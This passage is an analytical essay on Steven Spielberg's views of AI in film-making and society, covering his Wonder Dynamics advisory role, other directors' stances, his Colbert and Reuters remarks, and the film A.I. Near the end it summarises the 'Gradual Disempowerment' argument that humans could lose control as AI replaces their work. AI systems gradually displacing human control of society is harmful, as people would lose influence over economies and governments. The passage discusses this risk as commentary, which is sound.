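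He also has a link to Wonder Dynamics, which sells AI to film-makers. *Wonder Dynamics raises $2.5M seed to equip indie filmmakers with AI-powered VFX*, a TechCrunch article reposted by the investor MaC Venture Capital, names him and the director Joe Russo as members of the company's advisory board. Tye Sheridan, who founded the company with the film-maker Nikola Todorovic, had starred in Spielberg's *Ready Player One*. The article predates the release of the company's product in March 2023. It does not describe what Spielberg did as an adviser, and he may have left the role long before he spoke to Reuters.

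The product takes a video of a person acting and replaces the person with a digital character. According to *The AI Making Indie Sci-Fi Budgets Possible (James Cameron’s Team Agrees)* (Barmack, 2025), it matches the movement, lighting and camera automatically, without a motion-capture suit or manual animation. The founders said they wanted to automate the "objective" part of effects work and leave artists the "subjective" part. Spielberg draws much the same line between legwork and creative decisions. But animators do some of that objective work for a living, and he worries about jobs like theirs.

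Advising the company makes it harder to present Spielberg as a director who wants nothing to do with AI, though it doesn't mean he has used it on his own films.

### Where other directors stand

George Lucas, who created Indiana Jones with Spielberg, is far more relaxed about AI. In July 2026 he told the magazine *A Rabbit's Foot* that it makes films much easier to make. According to TechSpot's *George Lucas says rejecting AI is like choosing the horse and buggy* (2026), he compared its opponents to people who preferred horses because cars break down and need petrol. "There's nothing you can do about it," he said. Both men were early champions of CGI, but Lucas treats AI as inevitable, while Spielberg talks as if a director can still turn it down, at least on his own set.

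Christopher Nolan is more hostile to AI. In an interview with the French YouTuber Hugo Travers, he praised young people for dismissing AI videos as "AI slop", calling this "a very healthy skepticism". Dunn (2026) says in *Nolan and Lucas Have VERY Different Stances About AI in Movies* that Nolan completely rejects AI in films. In the remarks she quotes, he talks about how audiences react to AI and, unlike Spielberg, doesn't specify which jobs on a film he would let it do.

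Some directors close to Spielberg's projects like AI tools. TechSpot quotes Gareth Edwards, who directed *Jurassic World: Rebirth* with Spielberg as executive producer, calling generative AI a "genius at helping you". In 2025, Industrial Light & Magic (ILM) released a two-minute AI-generated video of hybrid animals.

Martin Scorsese has gone further than Spielberg in practice. According to The Independent, he said in June 2026 that he found it "creatively freeing" to use AI to make storyboard images of locations and characters. He made the remark in a video from Black Forest Labs, an AI company he advises, so he has an interest in the product. He said he had always struggled to convey to his cast and crew what he sees in his head. Spielberg has less use for this tool, since he shot some of his best-known films without storyboards, but his rule for production designers seems to allow it, provided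 a person chooses the final image.

Scorsese's critics objected to his use of AI regardless of who had the final word. Karla Ortiz, an artist who worked on *Black Panther*, accused him of throwing every storyboard artist he had ever worked with "under the bus", and said the company had probably trained its models on those artists' drawings. The animation director Samuel Deats said he could storyboard a shot in seconds and saw no need for AI "built on the stolen work of millions of artists". A production designer who used AI to generate set designs for Spielberg would face the same complaint from the concept artists who draw them now.

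## What does Spielberg expect AI to do to society?

Spielberg has said far less about AI in society than about AI in film-making. Nearly all his warnings about what AI could do to humanity come from a 2023 interview with Stephen Colbert. Since then he has mostly mentioned its benefits, and in May 2026 he said he had not made up his mind about AI as a whole.

### "Climbing a mountain"

In *Jurassic Park*, Ian Malcolm says the park's scientists were so busy finding out whether they could do it that they never considered whether they should. Colbert applied the line to the people developing AI, and Spielberg said he was worried about that. For such people, he said, "it's just about climbing a mountain and getting to the top". In Sportskeeda's fuller account, he said they look back down and ask whether what they have made will serve humanity only after they reach the top.

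Spielberg's charge that inventors ask too late whether they should build something is milder than Malcolm's charge that scientists never ask, but the delay could do as much damage. A successful company has investors, customers and close rivals, so it will find it hard to conclude that it shouldn't have built its product.

No Film School's *What Every Filmmaker Can Learn From Spielberg's Take on AI* gives a shorter, tidier version of the quotation and attributes Colbert's *Jurassic Park* reference to Spielberg. The article came out in 2026 and does not date the clip, so readers could easily mistake three-year-old remarks for new ones.

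Spielberg also told Colbert, "I don't think it's about morality." Big Think took him to mean that AI developers are fixated on making progress, not unethical. He could also have meant that they don't think about morality at all, which wouldn't make them villains either.

Big Think also called the comment "seemingly oblivious" to what AI developers themselves had done. Spielberg was wrong about when developers ask Malcolm's question, since some had asked it early and in public. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But asking early did not stop them. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, and all three companies went on building stronger systems,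 often arguing that someone less careful would otherwise build them first.

### A joke about a cookbook

Spielberg also joked to Colbert that AI would turn out like "To Serve Man", a 1962 episode of *The Twilight Zone* in which, as he put it, "we're on the menu". In the episode, aliens offer to end hunger and war, and they leave behind a book. When codebreakers work out that its title is *To Serve Man*, people relax and begin signing up for trips to the aliens' planet. One codebreaker later discovers that the book is a cookbook, but too late to save her colleague, who is already boarding the ship.

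Spielberg had just been talking about whether inventions "serve" humanity, which probably prompted the pun. The episode is about people who accept gifts without finding out what the giver wants, though Fox News presented the joke as being about robots gaining control of us. The joke suggests that Spielberg was wary of promises about AI, but it is poor evidence that he expects AI to wipe people out. It also doesn't fit his own argument very well, because the aliens planned the harm from the start and his mountaineers haven't thought that far ahead.

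### What *A.I.* was about

In *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, a company builds David, an android boy, to love whoever activates him, and gives him to a couple whose son is in suspended animation. When the son recovers, the mother abandons David in a forest. He goes looking for the Blue Fairy from *Pinocchio*, because he thinks she can make him a real boy and his mother will then love him again. He ends up trapped under the sea, begging a statue of the fairy for help. When machines find him two thousand years later, humans have died out.

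Spielberg told Colbert that he had already told the story of AI and humanity in *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*. In his summary, people thought only about whether they could build the "Super Mechas", built them, and "basically defaulted to their own creations". The Super Mechas are the slender figures at the end of the film, whom many viewers took for aliens. According to Spielberg, they are devoted to David because he was "touched by human hands".

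The film supports only part of this summary. *A.I. Artificial Intelligence Wanted Us to Cherish Our Humanity* (2021) points out that humanity seems to have destroyed itself through environmental collapse, and that its machines were servants who would go to their own destruction if ordered. The machines therefore inherit the Earth without seizing it. "Defaulted" can describe an inheritance, and another android does tell David that only machines will be left at the end. But someone who hadn't seen the film would probably take the summary to mean that people died out because they handed everything over to AI.

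Two years later, Spielberg described the film differently. TimesLIVE quotes him as telling Reuters that it "wasn't about artificial intelligence as much as it was about sentient existence", and about whether a mother can love a robot child. He said it was "not where AI is taking us today". Both accounts can be true, since he was describing the ending to Colbert and the rest of the story to Reuters. The account he gave Reuters describes the film better, because most of the film is about a child who wants his mother. It also makes *A.I.* much less useful as a warning about what happens when machines write our books, since by that account the film isn't about where AI is going.

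Critics still connect the film with current AI. In the 25th-anniversary essay, Spilde argues that it "foretold our solitude" and finds it alarmingly urgent in the era of ChatGPT. Spielberg himself does not seem to have compared David with a chatbot.

The comparison is a good one, although chatbots reverse the film's problem. David loves a woman who cannot go on loving him, whereas chatbot users may become attached to software that, on Spielberg's own view of sentience, cannot love them. In February 2023, a few weeks before the Colbert interview, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika stopped it from taking part in erotic conversations, and some users described their feelings as grief. In the film, Spielberg asked whether a person can love a sentient machine, but some people evidently don't need the machine to be sentient.

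Spielberg also told Reuters that "eventually there will be a convergence between AI and robotics." This had already begun three months earlier, when Google DeepMind had announced Gemini Robotics, a model that controls robots using camera images and instructions in ordinary language. Spielberg gave no date and did not say whether he welcomed this. He had just contrasted today's AI with David, so he may have meant that machines with bodies like David's were still to come.

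### Medicine, schools and China

The benefits Spielberg names are mostly outside the arts. He told Reuters that AI could help find a cure for cancer and other diseases "if used responsibly and morally". At SXSW in March 2026, he said he saw value in using it in "many disciplines". Two months later, in *Reach for Greatness with Steven Spielberg* (IMO with Michelle Obama and Craig Robinson, 2026), he mentioned medicine again and said AI could help put together a curriculum and get schoolchildren more interested in their lessons.

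Using AI in medicine is consistent with his objections to AI in art, because a patient doesn't need a drug to express anyone's point of view, and a clinical trial can show whether it works. His condition about morality is harder to reconcile with what he told Colbert. If inventors don't think about morality until they reach their goal, someone else has to make sure they behave responsibly, and Spielberg has not said who.

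Education is a less obvious choice because a curriculum, like a script, requires someone to decide what to include, such as which wars a history course covers and whose accounts the pupils read. A teacher might object to a computer making those decisions, much as Spielberg objects to one in the writers' room. Spielberg may have been thinking only of an assistant for teachers, but he did not say that a teacher should have the final word, although a moment later he said that a person should have it in creative work.

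Spielberg is connected to one cautious use of AI in teaching through what is now the USC Shoah Foundation, which he founded in 1994 to record the testimony of Holocaust survivors. Its project *Dimensions in Testimony* lets students and museum visitors put questions to a survivor on a screen. Software interprets each question and selects the best match from answers the survivor recorded in advance, without generating new ones. Spielberg did not mention the project when he talked about schools on *IMO*.

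Obama had asked Spielberg what "crystal ball" he used to foresee such things, but Spielberg did not claim to be able to predict the future. He said he was "withholding judgment on AI" until he saw how people were really using it, though he then gave quite firm judgments about writing and directing.

He added that he had been reading that people in China used AI more often and better. TheWrap quotes him as saying China is ahead of the United States "in AI", but the automatic transcript of IMO with Michelle Obama and Craig Robinson has "in its use of AI". Automatic transcripts make mistakes, so the wording should be checked against the recording. The transcript's narrower wording fits better with the rest of his answer, which is all about use.

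The broader claim is doubtful, at least for the most capable models. American companies have usually led the performance rankings, and some of them have accused Chinese developers of training on their models' output. The narrower claim is hard to check. A country with weaker models can still use them in more places, but Spielberg gave no figures and did not say what he had been reading. He also said he was not certain how China was using AI, so he gave little support for the word "better".

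### Faked images in *Disclosure Day*

*Disclosure Day* also touches on the possibility that AI may lead people to stop believing what they see on video. Near the end of the film, a whistleblower and Emily Blunt's weather presenter release footage of aliens. News networks run it through an AI detector, which finds it genuine. The whole world watches, and a war between North Korea and the West does not happen.

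404 Media's *Disclosure Day's Delusion* (2026) calls this premise hopelessly naive. It argues that real viewers would dismiss the footage as AI-generated, and that detectors are often wrong and are AI tools themselves. It adds that the public has already seen similar videos from the US military and showed little interest.

Film-makers can normally dismiss this kind of complaint, but Spielberg has made that harder by telling the Associated Press that he does not regard *Disclosure Day* as science fiction (Coyle, 2026, *Steven Spielberg on his faith in alien life*). Still, the detector scene is weak evidence of what he thinks about faked images. David Koepp wrote the screenplay from Spielberg's 50-page treatment, and a thriller needs some quick way to establish that its videos are real.

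No remark by Spielberg about AI-generated fakes has turned up in his interviews for the film. He talks about empathy in several of them, but does not connect it with AI in the published quotations. Coyle writes, in a paraphrase, that AI does not make Spielberg "fret for the future of movies"; the same sentence also covers streaming and franchises. In the quotation that follows, Spielberg says audiences give him faith because they still want to sit in the dark with strangers and watch a film.

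### Regulation, copyright and human control

Spielberg does not appear to have said how governments should regulate AI, or whether companies should need permission to train it on copyrighted work. His silence on copyright is more surprising, because studios and artists have fought over it for years and a video generator could learn to imitate his many films.

He had several chances to sign an open letter:

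- In March 2023, less than three weeks after the Colbert broadcast, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months.
- In March 2025, more than 400 people from the entertainment world, including Ben Stiller and Cate Blanchett, urged the Trump administration not to weaken copyright protection for the benefit of AI companies.
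- In October 2025, another statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it.

There are no known reports of Spielberg signing any of them. The first and third have tens of thousands of signatures, so only a search of the full lists could rule it out. Not signing would be weak evidence of his views, since people decline to sign such letters for many reasons.

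Spielberg came closest to discussing the loss of human control when he told Colbert that the people in *A.I.* had "defaulted" to their creations and that we were giving a computer autonomy over our point of view. In both remarks, people give control away without machines having to rebel. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, develops a similar worry, arguing that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. If AI replaces enough of that work and participation, people could lose their influence even if no single system tries to seize power. Spielberg has not made that argument, but his fear of a culture whose books and music come from machines would fit it.

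On *IMO*, Spielberg discussed the future of work only by giving personal advice. Anna, a 24-year-old aspiring writer from Colorado, had written in because she feared AI would take the entry-level jobs that could give her a start. He told her to persevere, keep writing, post her work online and make short films on her phone. This is decent advice for Anna, but it would not create more entry-level jobs.
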